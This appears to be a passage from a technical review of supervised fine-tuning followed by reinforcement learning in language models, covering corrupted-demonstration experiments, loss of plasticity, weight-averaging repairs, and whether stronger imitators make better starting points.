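| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |

Much of the rebound came from knowledge test scores that rose above their earlier level, while the lost ability to follow instructions hardly returned. Rewarding correct mathematics does little to train that ability. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B regained only about a third of its average loss.

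Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cope with its mistakes. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made two small models better at recovering from wrong turns after SFT on successful solutions had stopped helping.

### Planting errors on purpose

The cleanest test would be to plant a known error in the demonstrations and track it through reinforcement learning. Such experiments are rare, so of all the ways imitation might trap a learner, copied mistakes have the least direct evidence. The most thorough attempt found that the copied errors hardly trapped the learner.

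In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted errors into solutions to school mathematics problems. They used six kinds of error that a model had made in an earlier run, such as using the wrong operation or skipping a step. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions, in either the first or the last equation, and carried each error through the later steps. This gave 361 versions of the data, including an uncorrupted baseline. They ran SFT on OLMo-2-1B with each version, then applied the same GRPO training.

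SFT on correct solutions gave a pass@2 of 43.6%, while SFT with every solution corrupted averaged 13.8%. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst version finished 1.8 points below the uncorrupted one. The model recovered even from the lowest starting accuracy, where SFT had left it with almost no correct answers. GRPO without SFT reached only 35%.

The conditions favoured recovery. In most versions the final answer was wrong, so imitating the error lost the full reward. The KL coefficient was 0.01, so a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰. Some versions paired correct working with a wrong final answer, so the model mainly had to learn to report the number it had already worked out. Training also continued until performance levelled off.

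In a third of the corrupted versions, the working was wrong but the final answer was right. These errors are the most likely to survive, because a reward for the final answer doesn't penalise them. But Misra and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether the faulty working persisted.

The team also tried SFT on eight wrong three-line sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The model then scored 69.3% after GRPO, compared with 60.9% when the eight sums were correct and 60.7% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer, which fits the earlier finding that wrong solutions can teach useful habits. But wrong sums are unlikely to raise the score eight points more than correct ones, so chance may explain some of these differences.

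Inserted errors may also be easier to remove than natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to notice and correct inserted errors. The models learned to do this but did not learn to correct their own errors, even though the two sets looked similar overall. The natural errors depended on context in a way the inserted ones did not.

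## When heavy imitation makes a network hard to retrain

A learner may try the right actions often and get accurate rewards for them, yet still learn slowly because its parameters respond badly to training. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It might explain why Aphale and Liu's smoothed model began reinforcement learning with plenty of correct answers and soon got worse. Plasticity is how readily further training can change a policy, so two networks that currently behave identically, with the same entropy and coverage, can differ in it.

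### Two networks that behave alike

Take a network with a single hidden unit of a common type, a ReLU, which passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The network chooses between two actions, and the gap between their scores is

v · max(0, u),

where u and v are its only weights. In network A, u = 1 and v = 0. In network B, u = −1 and v = 1. The gap is zero in both, so both choose each action half the time, and no test of their answers could tell them apart.

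Suppose the first action earns more reward, so a wider gap is better. In network A, raising v to 0.1 widens the gap by 0.1, and learning begins. In network B, the unit is inactive, so no small change to either weight moves the gap away from zero. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and the network never learns. A real network has many thousands of units, and inactive ones are more likely to slow learning than to stop it.

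### From image classifiers to Atari games

Much of the modern work on the problem starts from *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019). They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, a procedure called a warm start. The result was worse than training on everything from random weights, though they expected it to be at least as good. With one optimizer, accuracy on new images was 51.7% after the warm start and 56.2% without it. With another, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Even a few passes through the first half lowered accuracy somewhat. Some settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from random weights.

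The warm start made the network generalise less well, even though both networks fitted their training images perfectly. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, treat fitting new data and generalising from it as separate abilities. They first trained networks on small samples with many wrong labels, then on full, clean datasets. The networks still fitted the new data almost perfectly but did worse on test images, and methods designed to keep networks able to fit new data did not help.

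In reinforcement learning the damage can be more severe. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had one agent play a repeating sequence of Atari games, with 20 million frames on each. The agent learned more slowly each time it returned to a game, and sometimes stopped improving. On its tenth visit to Alien, its weights moved only 20% as far as on the first, even though its errors had grown. Almost all the units in its later layers had become inactive, and the gradients had nearly vanished, much as in network B. Replacing each ReLU with a pair, one responding to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, let the agent keep learning.

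Switching between Atari games is a much bigger change than going from worked mathematics solutions to mathematics problems. But plasticity can fall even when the task stays the same. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained agents to collect jewels in small mazes using PPO, the method GRPO is derived from. Each round used 100 new mazes of the same kind. An agent that kept its weights from round to round ended up doing worse than one that started each round from random weights.

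### Suspected causes

Large weights may be one reason a network becomes hard to retrain. Common optimizers move each weight by a limited amount per update, so a weight of 10 takes about ten times as many updates as a weight of 1 to change by the same proportion. In Juliani and Ash's mazes, agents with larger weights and more inactive units tended to lose more plasticity. When the researchers considered all their measurements together, weight size still predicted performance on the training mazes, but the number of inactive units did not. They point out that this doesn't establish a cause.

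Another possible cause is a sharp loss surface, where a small change in the weights changes the training loss abruptly. If the loss is c·w²/2 for some weight w, where c measures the sharpness, an update with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηc). Once ηc exceeds 2, each update overshoots by more than the last. If the surface is 100 times as sharp in one direction, the learning rate must therefore be 100 times smaller to stay stable, which slows progress in every other direction.

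None of the proposed causes explains every case. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) tested several, including shrinking updates, inactive units and growing weights, and found that none was sufficient across all its experiments. It instead proposes an explanation based on the curvature of the loss surface. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, concludes that inactive units may be a symptom rather than a cause. In Lee and colleagues' image experiments, neither weight size nor the share of active units consistently tracked test accuracy.

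Engineers can't yet determine a network's plasticity by inspecting it. The only reliable test is to train it further and see how well it learns.

### Thirty-two passes through the same solutions

*When RL Fails after SFT* applies the idea to imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The team started from EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text excluded the test problems, and trained it on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. One version went through the solutions twice and the other 32 times. Because the learning rate was constant, the two versions differed only in the length of training.

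Training loss fell from 0.111 after two passes to 0.002 after 32, which means the typical probability of the next demonstrated token rose from about 0.895 to 0.998. By then the model had nearly memorized the solutions. The two-pass and 32-pass models are the moderate and heavy SFT models compared earlier, so the extra passes cut entropy by almost 90% while hardly changing accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. Two passes moved the weights modestly and fairly evenly, while 32 passes moved them much further overall and a small number of them extremely far.

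Both versions then went through the same GRPO training, with eight answers per problem. The heavily trained model had larger gradients throughout, but its weights moved less. Its average score, which gives equal weight to mathematics and to other subjects, rose by 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the moderately trained model.

With AdamW, the optimizer the team used, weights can move little even when their gradients are large. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives the update rule, in which each weight moves by the learning rate times a running average of its gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying every gradient by ten therefore leaves the step unchanged. A gradient that alternates between +10 and −10 averages out to almost nothing and barely moves the weight, while a steady gradient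 of 0.1 moves it by about the full learning rate at each step. The heavily trained model's gradients were probably large but erratic, as one would expect on a sharp loss surface.

This is nearly the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues saw in their Atari agent, whose gradients collapsed. It also doesn't fit Aphale and Liu's account of their failed runs, in which the gradient vanishes. "Loss of plasticity" may refer to several different conditions with the same result.

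### Pulling the weights back

The team's repair, which they call Rejuvenation, takes a few minutes on one graphics processor and comes between SFT and reinforcement learning. It begins by averaging each weight of the heavily trained model with the same weight in the base model, the one from before SFT:

θ = α·θ(heavily trained) + (1 − α)·θ(base).

With α = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, this halves every change that SFT made. A weight that moved from 1.0 to 1.2 goes back to 1.1, and one that moved from 1.0 to 9.0 goes back to 5.0.

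The next step completely resets selected neurons to their values in the base model. To choose them, the team ran both models on sample answers and found the tokens where SFT had reduced entropy most, which were mainly logical connectives rather than facts or calculations. They then estimated how much each neuron had contributed to the score of the chosen token and selected the top 1% for each token. Many of these neurons were in the attention parts of the last few layers, and the selection was largely the same across different sample problems.

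The table gives average scores before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics column covers five benchmarks, and the "other subjects" column covers three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. DFT is a variant of SFT that weights each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, to limit overconfidence.

| Model at the handoff | Mathematics | Other subjects | Overall |
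|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 10.8 → 20.0 | 7.4 → 14.1 | 9.1 → 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 11.8 → 17.5 | 8.3 → 12.2 | 10.0 → 14.9 |
| 32 passes of DFT | 11.7 → 18.3 | 5.4 → 12.1 | 8.5 → 15.2 |
| 32 passes of SFT, averaged only | not reported → 19.3 | not reported → 14.8 | not reported → 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT, averaged and reset | 8.1 → 19.7 | 2.8 → 15.3 | 5.4 → 17.5 |

The repair nearly halved the model's overall score, but reinforcement learning then raised it above the scores of both unrepaired models. Most of the improvement came from averaging. The evidence that the neuron reset helped is weak, because its benefit depended on how many neurons the team reset. Overall scores were 16.7, 17.5, 17.3 and 15.6 when the team selected the top 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of neurons for each token, so two of the four settings did worse than averaging alone.

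In mathematics, the repaired model only caught up with the model that had stopped after two passes. Its lead comes from three tests in other subjects, where the scores are hard to interpret. Guessing would earn about 25% on the first two tests, which offer four options per question, and about 10% on the third, which offers up to ten. After reinforcement learning, the moderately trained model scored below chance on all three, with 13.2%, 22.9% and 6.2%. It was probably failing to finish its answers or to state them in a form that the grader recognises, so some of the repaired model's advantage may come from format.

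The team also tried the repair on Qwen3-8B, trained as a tool-using customer service agent. After reinforcement learning, the heavily trained version succeeded on 70.3% of retail tasks, the repaired version on 77.0% and the moderately trained version on 78.3%. On airline tasks, which the training had not included, the order was reversed, with the heavily trained version at 19.9%, the repaired version at 17.5% and the moderately trained version at 16.1%. The team gives no scores from before reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much each version gained from it.

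### Weights or entropy?

The mathematics results show that 32 passes of SFT made this model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than two passes did. It is unclear whether loss of plasticity was the reason, because heavy SFT both lowered entropy and distorted the weights, and the repair partly reversed both changes.

Low entropy could account for much of the damage, since GRPO needs groups with both right and wrong answers. The difference between pass@k and pass@1 sets a lower limit on the share of problems for which k attempts produce both. On MATH-500, this difference was 15.3 points after two passes and 11.2 after 32. The heavily trained model therefore probably had fewer problems to learn from, regardless of the state of its weights. The team also explains the neuron reset in terms of entropy, arguing that it makes alternative tokens available again and so helps the model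 explore.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a similar pattern and attributes it to exploration alone. A model trained with the paper's method, which limits each SFT update, began reinforcement learning with higher entropy than an ordinary SFT model. It started slowly, then improved faster and finished ahead. But limiting each update probably also kept the weights closer to the base model, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations either.

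The heavily trained model's larger gradients are the best evidence that the weights mattered. Low entropy alone should make gradients smaller. With two options of probability p and 1 − p, the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to a score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.09 to about 0.01 as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The larger gradients therefore suggest that the model's scores had become more sensitive to small changes in the weights. This is consistent with a sharp loss surface, but it doesn't show how much of the lost improvement the sharpness caused.

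Ash and Adams had found the same ambiguity in image classifiers. Their remedy, *shrink and perturb*, multiplies every weight by a number below one and adds a little noise. In a simple ReLU network with three layers, multiplying the weights by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.993 to 0.75. The same option still ranks first, but the entropy is much higher. Starting the next round of training from these shrunken weights removed the harm from the warm start and was still much faster than training from scratch.

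Ash and Adams tested whether the higher entropy was responsible by shrinking only the last layer, which also raises entropy, and separately by penalizing confident predictions during training. Neither closed the gap, so restoring entropy was not enough for image classifiers, and the rest of the network had to change too. This supports the idea that the weights matter. But a classifier receives the correct label for every image and has no need to explore, while a language model under GRPO learns only from answers it happens to sample, so entropy could matter far more to it. An experimenter would have to change one while holding the other fixed to separate the two explanations in a language model.

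The repair's effect on the moderately trained model also fits poorly with the plasticity explanation. The repair slightly raised the overall score after reinforcement learning, from 17.0 to 17.6, but it lowered the mathematics score from 20.0 to 18.9 while raising the score in other subjects from 14.1 to 16.3. The team takes this as a sign that even two passes leave some rigidity. A simpler explanation is that averaging with the base model restores general abilities that SFT on mathematics had weakened, while making the model somewhat worse at mathematics. Averaging might do the same for a heavily trained model that had lost no plasticity.

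### What 32 passes say about ordinary training

Few engineers would make 32 passes through a set of worked solutions. Even Aphale and Liu's longest run made only 5.8. The experiment is a stress test, and its results show no sign of harm from two passes in the subject used for training.

Ordinary SFT may even stop too early. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, used up to 889,000 worked solutions and found that the best time to switch to reinforcement learning was when the loss on held-out solutions had levelled off or just begun to rise. Mild overfitting was therefore harmless in their experiments, but a training loss of 0.002 suggests a model far beyond that stage.

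Ding and colleagues use the word "plasticity" differently. Their "RL plasticity" is the highest score that reinforcement learning could eventually reach minus the score after SFT. A model that could go from 60 to 80 has a plasticity of 20, while one that could go from 75 to 82 has a plasticity of only 7, even though it ends up better and its weights may be perfectly responsive. The repaired EvoLM-4B's gain also depends partly on its starting score. It gained 12.1 points, by far the most of any version, but it started 3.7 points below the moderately trained model and finished only half a point above it.

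The team had switched off weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so that the effects of long training would show fully. The usual setting would have changed little here, even though Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay during pretraining makes language models learn more from later fine-tuning. At the team's learning rate of 0.000003, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight by 0.00003% per update. Assuming 64 solutions per update, 32 passes take 50,000 updates, which would shrink the weight by about 1.5% in total. The team did use a weight decay of 0.1 for the customer service agent, and heavy SFT was still associated with a lower score on retail tasks.

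Pretraining is a much longer period of imitation than SFT, so it may be more likely to cause plasticity loss. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on repeated cycles of eight languages, with five billion tokens per language in each cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Training on the other languages helped the larger models at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. This decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for the 83-million-parameter model, which had by then been trained on 280 billion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter.

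Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay grew more slowly than their size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline when they mixed the languages instead of rotating them. They reset the optimizer before each language, so its stored averages can't have caused the decline. They did not identify what in the weights caused it.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) likewise reports that very long pretraining makes models adapt less well. Its theory predicts the worst damage when the later task is unlike the earlier one, so SFT on mathematics followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics should be one of the safer combinations. However, both studies measured later supervised training, not learning from reward.

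### Pretrained networks and periodic resets

A network can lose some plasticity and still be a better starting point than random weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, measured both effects on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of practice on each. They scaled scores so that random play is 0 and human play is 1. Using recordings of a mediocre agent, they pretrained the part of the network that processes the screen to predict what would come next in the game, not to copy the agent's actions.

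| Network | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.161 |
| Pretrained, then trained further | 0.366 |
| Pretrained, then frozen | 0.451 |
| Pretrained, then trained further with periodic resets | 0.601 |

Every 40,000 updates, the resets returned the layers that choose actions to random weights but did not change the pretrained layers. The researchers argue that pretrained networks adapt so fast that they overfit to their first few experiences, and that the resets undo this. Pretraining by behaviour cloning also helped, scoring 0.413 with the pretrained layers frozen, but the researchers did not report combining it with resets.

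They also did not try resets on a network without pretraining, so the table can't show how much of the final gain came from undoing a problem that pretraining had caused. The 2024 experiments by Lee and colleagues provide a rough comparison. On the same benchmark, a small network without pretraining improved from 0.243 to 0.288 when its last layers were reset every 40,000 updates. That gain is much smaller than the rise from 0.366 to 0.601, but the two networks and their training differed in other ways.

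Resets of this kind suit Atari agents because these agents store past experience and can quickly relearn from it. But GRPO discards its samples after using them, and a language model with a random final layer could not write a sentence. Averaging with the base model is gentler because the model can still produce some correct answers for GRPO to start from.

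## Whether a better imitator is a better starting point

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models built from the same pretrained network. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning twice. R1-Zero showed that a model can learn to reason from reward without first copying worked solutions, yet DeepSeek added SFT when it wanted better performance. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because R1 also had two rounds of reinforcement learning.

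*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) contrasts DeepSeek's position that an initial "cold start" on worked solutions is necessary with a warning in Meta's Llama 4 report that too much SFT may constrain the reinforcement learning that follows. SFT is not strictly necessary, since R1-Zero was trained without it, and the Ring-Zero project has since skipped it on models with up to a trillion parameters. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning the standard approach for reasoning models, and the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats SFT on long solutions as a crucial foundation. For most engineers, the open question is how much SFT to do and on what data.

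Developers usually start reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the highest accuracy. Often one team runs SFT and another runs reinforcement learning, so the first team has an incentive to maximise its own score. Accuracy is a proxy for imitation, since a better imitator is strictly a model that gives the demonstrations higher probability. Niu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning after perfect imitation can only lower that probability. Suppose half the demonstrations give a right answer and half a wrong one. A perfect imitator has a loss of 0.69. After reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for the right answer, the loss rises to about 5, because the model now solves the problem almost every time and almost never writes the wrong answer. The theorem doesn't show which imitator to start from, since any change to a perfect imitator would raise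 its loss.

### The case for more SFT

The largest experiment in favour of SFT comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on between 1,000 and 889,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek models. They fitted a curve to each run,

P(x) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (C/x)^B),

where x is the amount of computation, P₀ the starting score and A the score that the curve approaches as x grows without limit. C is the computation needed for half the gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. The difference A − P₀ is the *headroom* (their "plasticity"). Because A is an extrapolation, it deserves some caution. If B is 1 and a run stops at four times C, it has made only 80% of the gain that the curve predicts.

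In a comparison on six mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning alone had a ceiling of 74.3 points, SFT alone reached 76.9, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 78.1. Reinforcement learning alone was faster at first than SFT on the large dataset, reaching about 71.5 within 25 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), but it hardly improved after that. SFT on 1,000 solutions was faster still, reaching 73.8 in 2.3 exaFLOPs, but it levelled off there.

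SFT on the full dataset also left more headroom, an average of 9.4 points, compared with 3.7 after SFT on either the 1,000 solutions or a random 102,000. The fitted ceiling was 81.1 when Ding and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning after 69.8 exaFLOPs of SFT on the full dataset, and 85.7 when they waited until the loss on held-out solutions had levelled off, which took 15 times as much computation. Continuing SFT until that loss had risen by more than 10% did harm on a dataset of easy problems.

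The result was starker for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model with little mathematical ability. These scores are the best measured within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, not extrapolations.

| Worked solutions used in SFT | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000, easy | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| 102,000, mixed | 53.2 | 55.1 |
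| 102,000, hard | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| 889,000 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

In these experiments, the better SFT model was always the better starting point. SFT scores spanned 43 points and reinforcement learning never added more than 3, so it could hardly have changed the ranking. Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek models. Comparing this approach with reinforcement learning alone therefore partly measures the benefit of having a stronger teacher.

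### Faults in the software

Ding and colleagues also tested methods that combine imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage, and found them unstable or worse than imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Several earlier papers had reported the opposite. Limozin and colleagues traced much of that disagreement to bugs in shared training software that had weakened the SFT models those papers used as baselines.

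To save memory, engineers often process a large batch in several small pieces and add up the gradients before changing the weights. A bug added to the DeepSpeed library in September 2024 passed on only the first piece's gradients when the optimizer ran on the CPU. With eight pieces, seven eighths of the data would not affect the weights. A second bug, in OpenRLHF and other programs, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter piece counts nine times as much as each token in the longer one.

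Correcting both faults raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0, mostly because of the first correction. After reinforcement learning, the corrected model scored 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best single-stage method. The gap was much wider with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 43.7 against 21.5 for the best single-stage method. After SFT, Llama began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, whereas two single-stage methods that the team reran started near zero and never passed 30%.

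Limozin and colleagues show that doing SFT properly before reinforcement learning works better than mixing the two. Their main comparisons include no run without SFT, so they don't show that SFT is worth doing at all. They also found that one rival's learning rate and batch size had lowered its SFT model's score by 5.5 points. Software and settings can each change an SFT score by about five points, which is as large as many of the effects in dispute.

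### High scores that mislead

Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU-hours to test whether SFT accuracy predicts the final result. They applied SFT to three models in many different ways, trained each resulting version further with GRPO, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

Training Mistral-NeMo-12B on more worked solutions raised its accuracy both before and after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same solutions helped less. Accuracy before reinforcement learning rose for up to four passes over them, but the final score stopped improving after two. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more solutions substantially raised accuracy before reinforcement learning but left the final score unchanged, and repeated passes lowered the final score.

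The choice of solutions also mattered. Llama-3-8B improved fastest during SFT on the shortest solutions, which were closest to its own writing, but it finished well below versions trained on a random selection. An intermediate length is probably best. Yu and colleagues' survey describes a study in which accuracy rose and then fell as solutions got longer. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

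Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors of final accuracy than SFT accuracy. They use the loss on held-out solutions and pass@64, the latter on the theory that GRPO mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones. When they varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it, the rank correlation between SFT accuracy and final accuracy was 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral. It rose to 0.94 and 0.90 with held-out loss, and to 0.95 and 0.92 with pass@64. SFT accuracy is still a useful guide, though a weaker one. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means that it puts about 78% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with about 90% for a correlation of 0.95.

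These correlations come from 16 SFT versions of Llama and 10 of Mistral. Kang and colleagues left out Qwen3 because they judged its final scores too close together to analyse, so nobody has tested the predictors on the model where they would be most useful. Held-out loss also isn't comparable between versions trained on different kinds of solutions, because part of the difference would reflect the data. Kang and colleagues ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which had the loss-averaging fault. Whether the more serious fault affected their runs depends on a memory setting that they don't report.

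Kang and colleagues agree with Ding and colleagues about when to stop SFT more than their titles suggest. Both found that reinforcement learning gives worse results once held-out loss has risen well above its minimum. Kang and colleagues also found that two passes through half the data usually beat one pass through all of it, so even they don't recommend the lightest possible SFT.

A single pass of SFT worked best in *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), where an agent clicks through a simulated app to reach a given screen. The team gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B between one and five passes, followed by reinforcement learning on individual clicks. The one-pass version started with lower rewards but learned faster and reached the highest final reward. These rewards were measured during training, so they are weaker evidence than success on new tasks. Some SFT was probably necessary, since the icons had random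 names and positions, and commercial models without special training reached the target screen in fewer than 2% of attempts.

### Weighting the demonstrations

If accuracy is the wrong target for SFT, engineers could choose another. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first compared existing ways of weighting tokens in the SFT loss, using program-generated logic puzzles. One rule trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on tokens to which the model already assigned a high probability. It gave the best accuracy before reinforcement learning and the worst afterwards, below ordinary SFT.

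Their explanation is that demonstrations often include steps the learner would not take. Suppose a demonstrator writes step A and then continues with B and C, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the learner would choose B and C with probabilities of only 0.1 and 0.2, it will rarely follow A with B and C when it practises alone. Teaching it to write A therefore leads it to a step from which it can't reliably continue.

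Their method, PEAR, therefore weights each token by how plausible the learner finds the rest of the solution. The weight of token t in a solution of T tokens is

Gₜ = γ^(T−t) · ∏ [ π(yⱼ) / πd(yⱼ) ],

where the product runs over all later tokens yⱼ. Here π is the learner's probability for a token, πd is the demonstrator's, and γ is 0.999. In the example, the product for step A is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.028, so A would hardly count. The actual method limits each later token to lowering the weight by about 8% or raising it by about 35%. One surprising word therefore makes little difference, but 50 in a row cut the weight to about 0.02.

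After identical GRPO training, PEAR beat ordinary SFT on average for every model in the mathematics tests. The gains were between four and six points for three models and 25 points for a fourth, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. That model scored only 1% on AIME 2024 after ordinary SFT and GRPO. This low score suggests that the extra SFT had damaged the model, in which case PEAR's large gain would come mostly from avoiding that damage. A simpler rule that used only the current token did no better than ordinary SFT on three of four models, which supports PEAR's emphasis on the tokens that follow.

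PEAR favours text to which the learner assigns high probability, but Kang and colleagues got poor final results from short solutions close to the learner's own style. Both findings can hold because PEAR reweights a fixed set of solutions that includes difficult ones, whereas choosing the shortest solutions discards the difficult ones.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a reversal and a different remedy in *PriFT*. They compared ordinary SFT with DFT, which weights tokens by the model's current probabilities. Likely tokens therefore get more training, which makes them likelier and increases their weight further. PriFT takes its weights from a frozen copy of the model from before SFT, so they stay fixed during training. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks. The first PriFT version weights tokens by their original probability,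 and the second drops tokens that ranked low among the alternatives.

| Method of SFT | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 3.3 |
| PriFT, by probability | 36.7 | 46.2 | 9.6 |
| PriFT, by rank | 39.2 | 47.7 | 8.4 |

DFT led ordinary SFT by 13 points before reinforcement learning and trailed it by three afterwards. Pass@16 would not have predicted this reversal, since DFT led on that too, by 57.4% to 55.0%. Pass@10 also gave the wrong prediction in Aphale and Liu's runs, so pass@k is less reliable than Kang and colleagues' correlations suggest. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT still led after reinforcement learning, but by less. The best method before reinforcement learning was also the best after it on both models, so a high SFT score doesn't have to mean a lower final score.

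### Why the results differ

One more study, Sun (2026), in *SignalReasoner*, trained a small model on graduate-level problems in wireless communication. The studies differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| Study | Models | Demonstrations | Passes of SFT | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | 1,000 to 889,000 | Varied, past the lowest held-out loss | Fitted ceiling, or best score in 200 steps |
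| Limozin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 46,000 | Fixed | Accuracy after 500 steps |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Qwen3-4B-Base | Varied in number and length | 1 to 8 | Best accuracy from at least four runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-Base (0.6B to 8B) and two 1.5B models | About 100,000 | 1 | Accuracy after a fixed amount of training |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen3-8B-Base | 100,000 | 1 | Average over 16 attempts |
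| *GUI Exploration Lab* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Routes through a simulated app | 1 to 5 | Reward during training |
| Sun | Qwen2.5-3B | 3,542 | 1 | Accuracy on 800 questions |

Some of the conflict is arithmetic. A final score is the SFT score plus the gain from reinforcement learning, so a weaker SFT model overtakes a stronger one only if its gain is larger by more than the initial gap. In the Llama-3.2-3B runs, the starting scores differed by up to 43 points and the gains by about two, so no large reversal was possible. In the PriFT comparison, the starting scores and the gains each differed by up to 16 points. SFT accuracy will therefore predict the outcome well when a study includes very weak SFT models, but poorly when the candidates are closely matched, as they are for engineers choosing between polished models.

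How SFT raises accuracy probably matters more. New solutions can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Repeated passes, or extra weight on tokens the model already rates as likely, can raise accuracy just by making it use its most likely approach more often. Reinforcement learning would have done that anyway, so these gains come earlier but add little to the final result. This would explain why more data helped in Ding and colleagues' runs and on Mistral, while repetition and DFT mainly helped before reinforcement learning. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

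Whether a better imitator is a better starting point can also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT on Sun's 3,542 demonstrations raised accuracy from 12.4% to 28.8% before reinforcement learning. GRPO then finished at 34.4% with SFT and 34.5% without it. With GMPO, a variant of GRPO that is less sensitive to a few extreme tokens, SFT raised the final score from 34.6% to 39.1%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the GMPO result is suggestive at best.

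### Weak models and unfamiliar tasks

A popular explanation for these conflicting results is that SFT helps weak pretrained models and harms strong ones. Llama-3.2-3B fits this explanation because it learned almost nothing from reward until SFT had taught it some mathematics. Mistral and Qwen3-4B-Base also fit, since Mistral benefited from more SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base mostly did not.

Zhang and colleagues' results count against the idea that a better imitator is a better starting point. They used reinforcement learning to train four sizes of Qwen3-Base on puzzles, with and without SFT first. The SFT puzzles came from a different collection.

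| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Ordinary SFT first | PEAR first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

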